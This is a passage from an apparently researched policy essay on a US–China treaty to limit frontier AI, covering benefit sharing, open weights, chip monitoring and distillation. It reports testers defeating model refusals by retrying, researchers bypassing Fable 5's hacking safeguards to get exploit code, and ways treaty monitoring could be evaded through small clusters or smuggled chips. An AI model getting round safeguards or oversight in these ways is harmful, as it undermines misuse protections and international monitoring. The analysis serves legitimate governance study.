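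Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than legal alternatives, even though the fund had already paid China to stop using it in foam. Once a factory has received its grant, the fund has little power over it, and the owner can save money by switching back to CFC-11.

The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their level before the increase (Park, Western and colleagues, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, 2021). But the increase had gone on for at least five years before it was discovered, and the treaty's system of national reports had missed it. Scientists found it because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and some of their stations happened to be downwind.

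The members have been slow to fill the gaps in this network. In July 2026 the fund's committee decided to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). In November the members failed to agree on arrangements for new stations, partly because potential host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data. The members are also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply, and have asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

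A secret AI training run would be harder to detect than secret CFC production because it releases no gas that foreign scientists can measure in the air. A large data centre can be identified by its power use and from satellite images, but neither shows whether it is training a new model or running an old one. An AI treaty would therefore need inspections or chip monitoring from the start.

### What a limit on frontier AI has in common with the ozone treaty

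Some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol would also help an AI treaty, but several of the most important are missing.

| Condition | CFCs around 1990 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe substitute | Available or in development for most uses | Only partial substitutes |
| Interests of leading companies | Could profit by selling substitutes | Would lose their most advanced products |
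| Cost of restraint | Experts could estimate it factory by factory | Nobody knows what the forgone models would be worth |
| Evidence of danger | Scientists had measured the ozone hole | Experts disagree about future risks |
| Effect of some cheating | Slower recovery of the ozone layer | Possibly the failure of the whole treaty |
| Power to withhold supplies | Weak against countries that made CFCs | Strong against countries that can't make advanced chips |

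The biggest problem with applying the Montreal Protocol's approach to AI is the lack of a safe substitute. People who bought a refrigerator didn't care which chemical cooled it, so manufacturers could replace CFCs. With frontier AI, the general ability that makes a model valuable to a scientist or a company is largely the same ability that makes it dangerous, so removing the danger would also remove much of the value.

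The 2025 AI draft would still allow existing models and specialised systems, which are partial substitutes for more powerful models and might meet most of the current needs of hospitals, schools and ordinary businesses. But a government that wants military advantage or a leading AI industry would still be giving up what it wants most. That sacrifice would also tend to grow over time if its people came to believe that a more powerful model could have cured a disease or made them richer.

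A cap on frontier AI might encourage companies to develop systems that are useful and demonstrably safe. CFC producers said that good substitutes were not in sight, but they found them soon after governments committed to limits. However, DuPont already knew what a substitute had to do and how to test it, while AI researchers don't yet have a reliable test for whether a model much more capable than humans would be safe. The draft's limits on research would also leave companies less freedom to look for a substitute than the ozone treaty did.

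Without a substitute, negotiators couldn't calculate an incremental cost as they did under the Montreal Protocol. They could agree to pay for inspections, moving chips to monitored sites or cancelled data centres, because these have a price. But the main cost to a country would be giving up the value of models that nobody has trained, and the country would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that value.

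A ten-year grace period like the Montreal Protocol's would also be dangerous in an AI treaty. Developing countries could keep using CFCs for another decade because the extra damage was limited and the ozone layer could still recover. But a country with ten extra years to train larger models might reach the frontier before its obligations began. An AI treaty could give poorer countries more time to register their chips or train inspectors, but the limit on training would have to apply to them from the start.

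Trade restrictions would give the founders of a US–China AI treaty more leverage than the founders of the Montreal Protocol had. If the main chip suppliers cooperated, a ban on selling chips to non-members would hurt most other countries more than the CFC ban hurt China and India, which could make CFCs themselves.

An AI treaty could also copy the fund's voting rules and the clause that protected countries when support failed to arrive. Copying the clause exactly would be risky because a country might use a late payment as an excuse to start a forbidden training run. A safer version could release the country from paying fees or hosting some inspections while keeping the training limit in force. Equal voting would be easier to copy, at least for decisions about benefits, but the United States and China would have to give up some of the control the 2025 draft reserves for them.

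## What could an AI treaty offer in exchange for restraint?

The founders of an AI treaty could offer other countries chips, access to models, money, protection or a vote. Finding something that a country couldn't get without joining would be harder, especially if the treaty halted frontier development, because the United States and China would have no new frontier models to share. Most published proposals avoid this problem by assuming that development continues.

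*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money earned from AI. The paper covers benefit sharing in general, so many of its examples involve no restraint in return.

### Resources for building AI

The main resources a treaty could offer are computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Computing power is probably the most attractive, because a country can use it to run existing models, adapt them or train its own. A thousand H100 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, not including a building, networking and electricity. The treaty's founders could instead give researchers and companies credits for time in someone else's data centre. Several countries could also build a shared pool of computing power,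 as European governments jointly fund particle accelerators at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments, international organisations, charities or cloud companies could pay.

A middle-income country with engineers and reliable electricity could probably start using cloud credits within weeks. A poor country would wait longer, because cloud credits, engineers and electricity are each of little use for AI without the others. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Training engineers takes years, and many then leave for better-paid jobs abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

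The founders could cancel cloud credits as soon as a country broke the treaty. They couldn't disable chips the country already had unless the chips contained some kind of remote lock, and they could never take back what its engineers had learned. For this reason, the founders would prefer to offer cloud credits, while a recipient would prefer to own its chips.

### Access to finished models

A country can also benefit from AI without building any. Its people can use a hosted model over the internet, but the owner keeps the model and can switch off their access. If a model is open-weight, they can get their own copy.

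Hosted access can be expensive for people in poor countries. In early 2025, the American company Anthropic charged $18 to send a million tokens (word fragments) to its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and get a million back. Dennis and colleagues put that at about 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Providing that much use each month to ten million people would have cost $2.16 billion a year at the list price, about half of what the Montreal Protocol's fund has approved since it began. The real cost to the founders would be lower, because list prices include a profit margin and the price of a given level of performance has been falling.

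Rich governments could pay part of the cost of AI for poorer countries, as they do for vaccines through Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. They could also lend these countries money to buy models from the lender's companies. The US Export-Import Bank has done this on a very small scale, approving nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. Or companies could charge less in poorer countries. OpenAI, for example, introduced a cheaper, more limited subscription in India in August 2025. But customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

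Hosted access would probably help people sooner than chips or training would, because anyone with a good internet connection could start at once. Middle-income countries would gain most at first. About a third of the world's people have no reliable connection, and many models work less well in languages other than English.

Access to AI models is also the easiest benefit to make conditional, since the owner can end it within minutes. But the threat of losing access works only if the country can't find a replacement. By early 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2. A treaty would therefore have to offer a discount, a guarantee or a better model.

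### Money

Recipients might prefer cash to chips or models of the same value, because they could spend it on clinics or roads as easily as on AI. AI companies could provide some of the cash. In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe and others suggested a Windfall Clause, under which a company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example if they reached a noticeable share of world economic output. A company can make this promise more easily before the profits exist, but it may abandon it later. OpenAI, for example, originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

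Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend the money abroad, though voters might object. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid. Alternatively, an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to member countries. The fund's income would rise if AI became very profitable, which is also when countries that compete on cheap labour would be most likely to lose jobs to AI.

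Cash from existing budgets could reach a poor country quickly through current aid programmes, while a windfall clause might not pay anything for decades. Only far larger sums would affect a middle-income country's decision about joining the treaty.

The founders could pay in instalments and stop if a country broke the treaty. But if the money went directly to individuals, they would lose it over something their government had done. Paying the government avoids that problem but makes it more likely that officials will waste or steal the money.

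### Offers from the United States and its allies

In two of the most detailed proposals, the offer would come from the United States and its allies rather than from the United States and China together. The first, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), takes its name and some of its logic from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks. They would also work together to keep the most dangerous systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members.

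In return for restraint, the countries that gained most from AI would have to help the others. Recipients could choose from cash, training, subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting those models to local needs, and reserved computing power to run them. Members would negotiate safety standards and enforce them at home, subject to inspections and reviews by other members. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier chips and models.

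O'Keefe wanted recipients to help design the benefits from the beginning. Some developing countries felt that the IAEA's aid had fallen short of its promises, and China might offer them technology with fewer conditions. The proposal was also meant to give countries an alternative to Chinese development projects.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed access to chips as the main incentive. An international agency would set safety rules for frontier AI and check that each country enforced them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. The agreement could work with just a few active members, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

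Chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country couldn't stockpile them and then ignore the rules. Belfield expected this to keep countries in the agreement. The agency would also promote access to AI and share its benefits. Belfield thought the agency would probably start without China, but that a Chinese government willing to accept the checks might eventually regain access to advanced chips.

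Belfield recognised that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the plan, because they import many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI. Such countries would have to accept new rules to keep buying chips, so the plan would be mostly a penalty (P) for them, not a benefit (A).

Neither proposal became policy. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order whose reporting rules Belfield had hoped to build on. That May, the administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have tied many countries' chip imports to security conditions. The United States still controls chip exports, but no international agency certifies the buyers.

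Rivalry with China would give the United States a reason to make these offers generous, because a country it disappointed might turn to China instead. But the rivalry would also make the offers less effective, since China could supply some of the same benefits without requiring restraint. If both powers founded the treaty, other countries would have no alternative supplier, so the founders could offer less and still persuade them to join.

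### Proposals that both powers could join

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI for countries the market serves badly. More speculatively, it could offer membership and its safe technology to countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit military AI development. They did not settle which governments would found or control it. They also doubted that access alone would do much for poor countries, which would need education, infrastructure and local businesses to use the technology. The Collaborative does not exist, though the UN has since created a scientific panel on AI that resembles another institution they proposed.

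Trade could be an incentive too. In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries that met common safety standards. To get a certificate, a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten think this would be a powerful incentive if the United States and China both took part. They cite Hoffman and others, who found that treaties tend to work better when they deal with trade or finance and include ways to enforce the rules.

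The founders would give up little under the trade plan, and like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, it would become more powerful as more countries joined. But a poor country that exports no AI products would lose only what it imports. Nobody has created the certifying organisation. The European Union keeps AI systems that break its rules out of its own market, but it doesn't require other countries to do the same.

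*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further, proposing a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in the 2025 draft, would be banned everywhere else. The United States and China could champion the laboratory with an initial group of other countries, but they would have to promise early on that every country could join. The laboratory would need to be in a neutral place, such as Singapore, with security as strict as that of a nuclear weapons programme.

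Members would share the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expected these to be scientific discoveries at first, such as new medicines, made with AI systems designed for one task. If the laboratory later managed to build safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits. Most members would not see the internal research, for security reasons. Members would have some influence over the project, but no frontier model of their own.

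Several later proposals kept the idea of a joint laboratory, but governments haven't built one. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed these proposals before recommending their own treaty, which would have to include the United States and China. They deliberately did not exempt an international laboratory.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines sharing money, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. This makes restraint part of benefit sharing, whereas in the other proposals restraint is what countries give in exchange for the benefits. The framework is a toolkit for governments, so who made the decisions would depend on who adopted it.

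The 2025 draft from Scher and colleagues would require the most restraint. They suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage countries to join, and that economic sanctions could follow if those benefits weren't enough. Under the draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that, unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. They justify this rule as a safety measure, not as a reward, but it would also give a country that wanted to keep a large data centre a strong reason to join.

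Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to coerce others. These countries could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Third states may see the draft's chip rules this way even if the founders are sincerely concerned about safety.

| Proposal | What members would get | What they would give up | Who would decide | China's role |
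|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Safe AI from a shared organisation | For example, loose regulation or some military AI | Not settled | Not settled |
| Trager and others, 2023 | Trade in AI products with certified countries | AI development and trade that break the standards | A certifying organisation | Could take part |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Discoveries and later profits from a joint laboratory | Large training runs outside the laboratory | Member states | Possible founder |
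| O'Keefe, 2024 | Models, computing power, training or cash | Unregulated frontier AI and some exports | Members, led by the US and its allies | Left open |
| Belfield, 2024 | Large imports of advanced chips | Unregulated frontier training | An international agency and the chip exporters | Probably outside at first |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Security and infrastructure for permitted uses | Large training runs and much AI research | The US and China at first | Founder |
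| Adan and colleagues, 2025 | Money, technology and skills | Dangerous capabilities | Whoever adopts the framework | Depends on who adopts it |

### What a halt would leave to share

A steady supply of better models would be the founders' most attractive offer, but a halt would rule it out. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China could share only the large general-purpose models that existed when the treaty began, and other countries could already buy or download most of those. Companies might have some finished but unreleased models, but the founders would have no more to offer after sharing these.

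Guaranteed access to the best existing models could still be valuable. Open-weight models normally keep catching up with hosted ones, so losing access to a particular hosted model matters only for a while. A halt would slow that catching up, because nobody could train a large new open-weight model, and the best hosted models might stay ahead for years. The founders would also have plenty of computing power to run them, since many of the chips that had been training new models would be available.

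Supplying chips would give the founders less leverage than Belfield expected. The draft bans the design of better AI chips, so a country's chips wouldn't go out of date, and the country would need new ones only to expand or to replace worn-out chips. The founders would have to rely more on inspecting chips and less on threatening to withhold the next generation.

Specialised AI, which the draft still permits, may be the most promising benefit under a halt, because it could keep improving. The founders could use prizes or guaranteed purchases to encourage companies to develop tools for diagnosing diseases or improving harvests, and share new ones with members every year. This would give countries a continuing reason to comply. But it would be hard to justify denying patients a medical tool because their government had refused to join, and if the founders gave the tool to everyone, it would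 no longer be a reason to join.

Money for benefits would still be available after a halt, but some sources would shrink. Investors value AI companies partly for the models they expect them to build, so a fund that owned shares in those companies could lose much of its value when the treaty took effect. The companies' profits would also be less likely to trigger a windfall clause. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The treaty's founders would probably have to pay for benefits from ordinary taxes while their AI companies were earning less.

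The treaty's founders could offer members protection, which doesn't depend on new models. The United States could promise to defend a country, as it did for Japan before Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both founders could also help members use existing AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Countries already share some security information with rivals when everyone benefits. For example, the United States gives China and other countries data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions.

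Giving other countries votes would require the founders to give up some control, but no money. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a say in decisions could be a form of benefit sharing. They cite a UN report that found only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the major international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries belonged to none. Scher and colleagues expect the treaty's Executive Council might admit countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. These criteria would favor the Netherlands, where ASML is based, much more than Kenya or Peru.

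A halt might also reduce what a country loses through restraint. A country that gave up frontier AI while the United States and China carried on would fall further behind every year, but if they stopped too, the gap would stay roughly the same. The near-frontier state in the earlier example refused an offer worth 10 units because joining was worth only 26 to it, while restraint meant losing 40. If a halt left only 10 units to offer, the state would join only if the halt also cut that loss to 26 or less. This is possible for a government that mainly fears falling behind, but less likely for one that wants powerful AI for its own sake.

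### Slower development in a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory like MAGIC would solve part of this problem because it would keep producing new benefits. Members could receive discoveries or access to better systems every year, and the founders could withhold future ones from a country that broke the rules. The offer would also become more attractive as the laboratory advanced, whereas the value of existing models would probably fade as people got used to them.

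The disadvantage of a joint laboratory is that it would still be developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues think moving the work there wouldn't solve the problem, because regulators and international bodies don't know how to make frontier AI safe either. Hausenloy and colleagues reply, in effect, that the laboratory would go slowly, first trying to build provably safe systems that match existing models and stopping if it couldn't. Its benefits would therefore depend on solving a scientific problem that might take decades. If researchers made no progress, members would be left with specialised systems and existing models, much as they would under a halt.

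Countries outside a laboratory would have to stop training large models while its members moved ahead. This would give them a stronger reason to join, but also a stronger reason to build a secret laboratory of their own. Members that couldn't see the research would have to trust those that could.

A treaty could use the two approaches one after the other. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be creating a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. The founders could promise each country that joined the halt a vote in that project and a share of whatever it produced. They would give up little at the time, but a government facing elections in two years might not give much weight to a share in a project that might be two decades away.

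## Can AI be shared without spreading what the treaty limits?

The founders of an AI treaty could share a lot fairly safely if they kept control of the models and the chips. The more control they gave up, the more easily a recipient could use their help to break the treaty, much as India used a Canadian research reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. AI also poses its own problem, because chips used to run a model for a hospital could be switched within hours to training a model the treaty forbids.

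### Four ways to share

| Form of sharing | How a recipient could misuse it | What the founders could check | What they could withdraw | What they couldn't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Copy the model's abilities from its answers, or get help with banned research | Accounts, questions and answers | Future access | Copying from answers already collected |
| Downloadable weights | Remove safeguards and train the model further | Almost nothing after the download | Nothing | The release itself |
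| Chips in a monitored centre | Train a forbidden model alongside permitted work | What the chips are doing, if the monitoring works | Computing time, unless the local government seizes the centre | The escape of a model trained there |
| Chips under national control | Train a model in secret | Sales records and perhaps the chips' location | New supplies, and old chips only if they have a remote lock | The spread of hidden chips |

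Hosted access carries the least risk, because the owner keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters), can see how people use the model and can cut them off. A recipient could still ask the model to help with banned AI research. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that leading American companies monitor for misuse "with mixed success", and that they must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Treaty members would face the same trade-off. Many governments would also dislike letting foreigners read their officials' questions.

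Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because people who have the weights can often reverse it. In the institute's tests on hacking tasks, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Recipients like open weights partly because the developer loses control, which lets them keep their data at home, adapt the model and rely on it not to change.

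The founders might give weights only to governments that promised to guard them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks authorities might be able to stop such a model from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a leaked copy could run on a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor.

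The risk depends on which model the founders share. Giving a country a model that anyone can already download adds no risk. Barnett, who helped write the 2025 draft, would let countries keep running existing models, assuming they are not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption gets harder to defend as models improve. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. If the founders thought a model like that was too dangerous to release, they could offer only hosted access.

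Chips under national control are also hard to recover. The 2025 draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents each, so the founders could hand over chips only in small lots. Ten thousand H100s would make 625 such clusters. A country might then try to train one model across many of them. The draft forbids this, but AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient ways to do it.

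Belfield suggested building chips that prove their location, or that connect to one another too slowly to form a large training cluster. Other chips would slow down or stop unless the supplier kept renewing a digital certificate. Barnett says such mechanisms still have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Until they do, Barnett would prefer countries to rent computing power from a few large data centres rather than buy chips in small numbers.

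### How quickly a shared data centre could break the limit

Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which the 2025 draft starts to require approval. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, they could do it in about a week.

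| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (limit on further training) | 10^24 FLOP (limit on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Downloaded weights matter because, as the first row shows, an undeclared cluster of 16 chips would take five years to train a forbidden model from scratch but only six months to reach the limit on further training of an existing one. The last row shows the problem with a shared data centre, where a government could use 10,000 chips to train a forbidden model in three days and monthly inspections might find nothing unusual.

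A country could easily need thousands of chips for ordinary use. Suppose ten million people each send a million tokens a month to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and get a million back. The model uses about 37 billion parameters to process each token, at roughly two operations per parameter, so this would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, enough to keep around 1,400 chips busy day and night. The country would actually need several times as many, because demand peaks at certain times and chips are usually less efficient at answering questions than at training.

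In a month, then, the country would use more computing power on permitted questions than the treaty allows for an entire training run. Counting operations wouldn't distinguish the two, so monitors would have to know what kind of work the chips were doing. One clue is that chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, while chips answering questions can work in small groups. The 2025 draft would rely first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, and later add tamper-resistant monitoring devices. If members stopped trusting these methods, they could demand to see everything the chips were running, which would take away the recipient's privacy, or have the chips switched off, which would take away the benefit.

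The founders would also care where the centre was. If it were in the recipient's country, the government could expel the inspectors and finish a forbidden training run before anyone agreed on a response. If it were abroad, the host could cut the connection.

Training one more model with 10^24 FLOP in three days would not be a catastrophe in itself, since dozens of existing models have already passed that level. The same 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which in 2024 was larger than any yet carried out. Inspectors would therefore have much longer to notice a serious attempt to reach the frontier, at least while reaching it still took that much compute.

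### What cheaper training does to a fixed limit

If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would fall 27-fold in three years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take only 3.7 × 10^22, and 16 chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years. A run at the full limit would then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. As training gets cheaper, more people can reproduce a dangerous model, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the "access effect".

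To keep capabilities where they started, the founders would have to lower the training limit 27-fold and shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to less than one. A third state that joined partly because its universities could keep small clusters private would lose this privacy within three years.

The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put that rate at roughly twofold to sixfold.

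| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years for a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 8 days |

At the sixfold rate, the training run would no longer need approval. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could train the model in about twelve minutes, so the rate presumably couldn't hold that long.

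A treaty might itself slow the decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more compute in larger training runs. If so, a cap on the size of runs would remove much of the gain. The draft's research ban is meant to stop the rest, but it would be hard to verify, and governments couldn't reverse improvements published before the treaty took effect.

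### Distillation

Even a recipient that never sees a model's weights can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that show the steps of the model's reasoning are especially useful.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say the companies extracted billions of tokens in breach of the American developers' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies got round regional restrictions by sending requests through resellers known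 as "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused the United States of trying to protect a monopoly and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

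The advisory contains many specific claims but little evidence that outsiders can check, and at least one detail looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. This is a much stronger claim than saying distillation took place, and a list of copied models can't establish it.

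Distillation is worrying for a treaty because it needs so little compute. Training an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on five billion tokens of another model's answers takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a fifth of the amount that would require approval, and 16 chips could do the training in about four days. The developer would then have a better model of its own, which the founders could not switch off.

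Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, though, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. Under a halt, it would make hosted access less valuable as a reward for restraint, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone a model stronger than the best existing ones. It would be more dangerous if a joint laboratory kept building stronger models and gave members hosted access to them.

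The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers would be a poor way to treat treaty members, because a hospital or university with unusually heavy use might be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

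The best open-weight models are about three to four months behind the best closed models in general ability, and somewhat further behind in hacking.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months for early 2026.

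In hacking, AISI's tests in mid-2026 put the leading open-weight model four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's later estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and a newer model, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the big jumps closed models made in April.

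If development continued, the founders could therefore offer members AI only a few months ahead of what everyone else could download. The founders would also have only those months to respond to a dangerous new ability before it appeared in a model that nobody could recall. If Chinese developers rely on distillation as heavily as the US agencies say, better defences against it could lengthen the lead.

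### Is nuclear non-proliferation the wrong model?

Many proposals for sharing AI borrow from nuclear treaties, and some critics think this is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, most of them unrelated to weapons. AI also becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

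The article's most important objection is that AI has no ingredient that suppliers can control as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Better algorithms can also do more with fewer chips, and people can copy a trained model any number of times. The article's preferred alternative is international standards for particular uses of AI, modeled on the rules for civil aviation.

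Belfield gave a partial answer in 2024, comparing a large training run to uranium enrichment, which inspectors can find and monitor. A finished model is intangible, but training a frontier model takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity. Fewer companies make that equipment than make its nuclear equivalent. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies.

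This reply is convincing for new chips and large training runs, but it does little to help with finished models or chips that have already gone missing. Even modest smuggling could defeat a limit as low as the 2025 draft's, since a thousand hidden H100s could train a forbidden model in a month. Belfield also accepts that the plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train across scattered chips.

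The critics' point about gradual value is weaker here, because the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence. The article acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, as the bomb did, but calls the idea unproven. Standards for particular uses, such as medical devices or bank loans, would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Where the line is clearer and where it is vaguer

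On paper, the limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run is at least as exact as the line between reactor fuel and bomb material. The treaty can also precisely distinguish training a model from running it, because training changes the model's parameters and running it usually doesn't. In one respect AI is easier to deal with than nuclear technology, because an ordinary uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs, while a model doesn't become stronger by answering questions.

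But the line between civilian and weapons material follows from physics. Ordinary reactor fuel is far too dilute for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh the material and notice if some is missing. No comparable fact about AI supports the choice of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the amount falls as methods improve. Barnett warns that governments may recognise the dangerous level only after a developer has crossed it. Inspectors also can't account for models as they do for uranium, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

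Permitted uses of AI can also contribute to forbidden ones. Some models get better results if they run for longer, without more training. Their answers can be used to train another model. The distinction between permitted and forbidden uses is least clear in research, because the draft bans work that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train but allows work on particular applications. A programmer might ask a hosted model to speed up code for analysing medical scans, and the faster code might make it cheaper to train a frontier model.

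## Why should other countries believe the promise of access?

A country that gave up developing frontier AI in return for access would need that access to last for decades, and recent history gives it little reason to expect that. In June 2026 the United States cut off its closest allies from two leading AI models without warning. It had earlier promised benefits to North Korea and Iran in return for nuclear restraint, and both bargains collapsed. A treaty could make access harder to withdraw, but the same protections would usually make it harder to punish a country that cheats.

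### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, with immediate effect, to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone.

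The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models could do the same, including China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But the government had some reason to worry, as a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had said on the day of release that his team got malicious answers out of Fable within hours.

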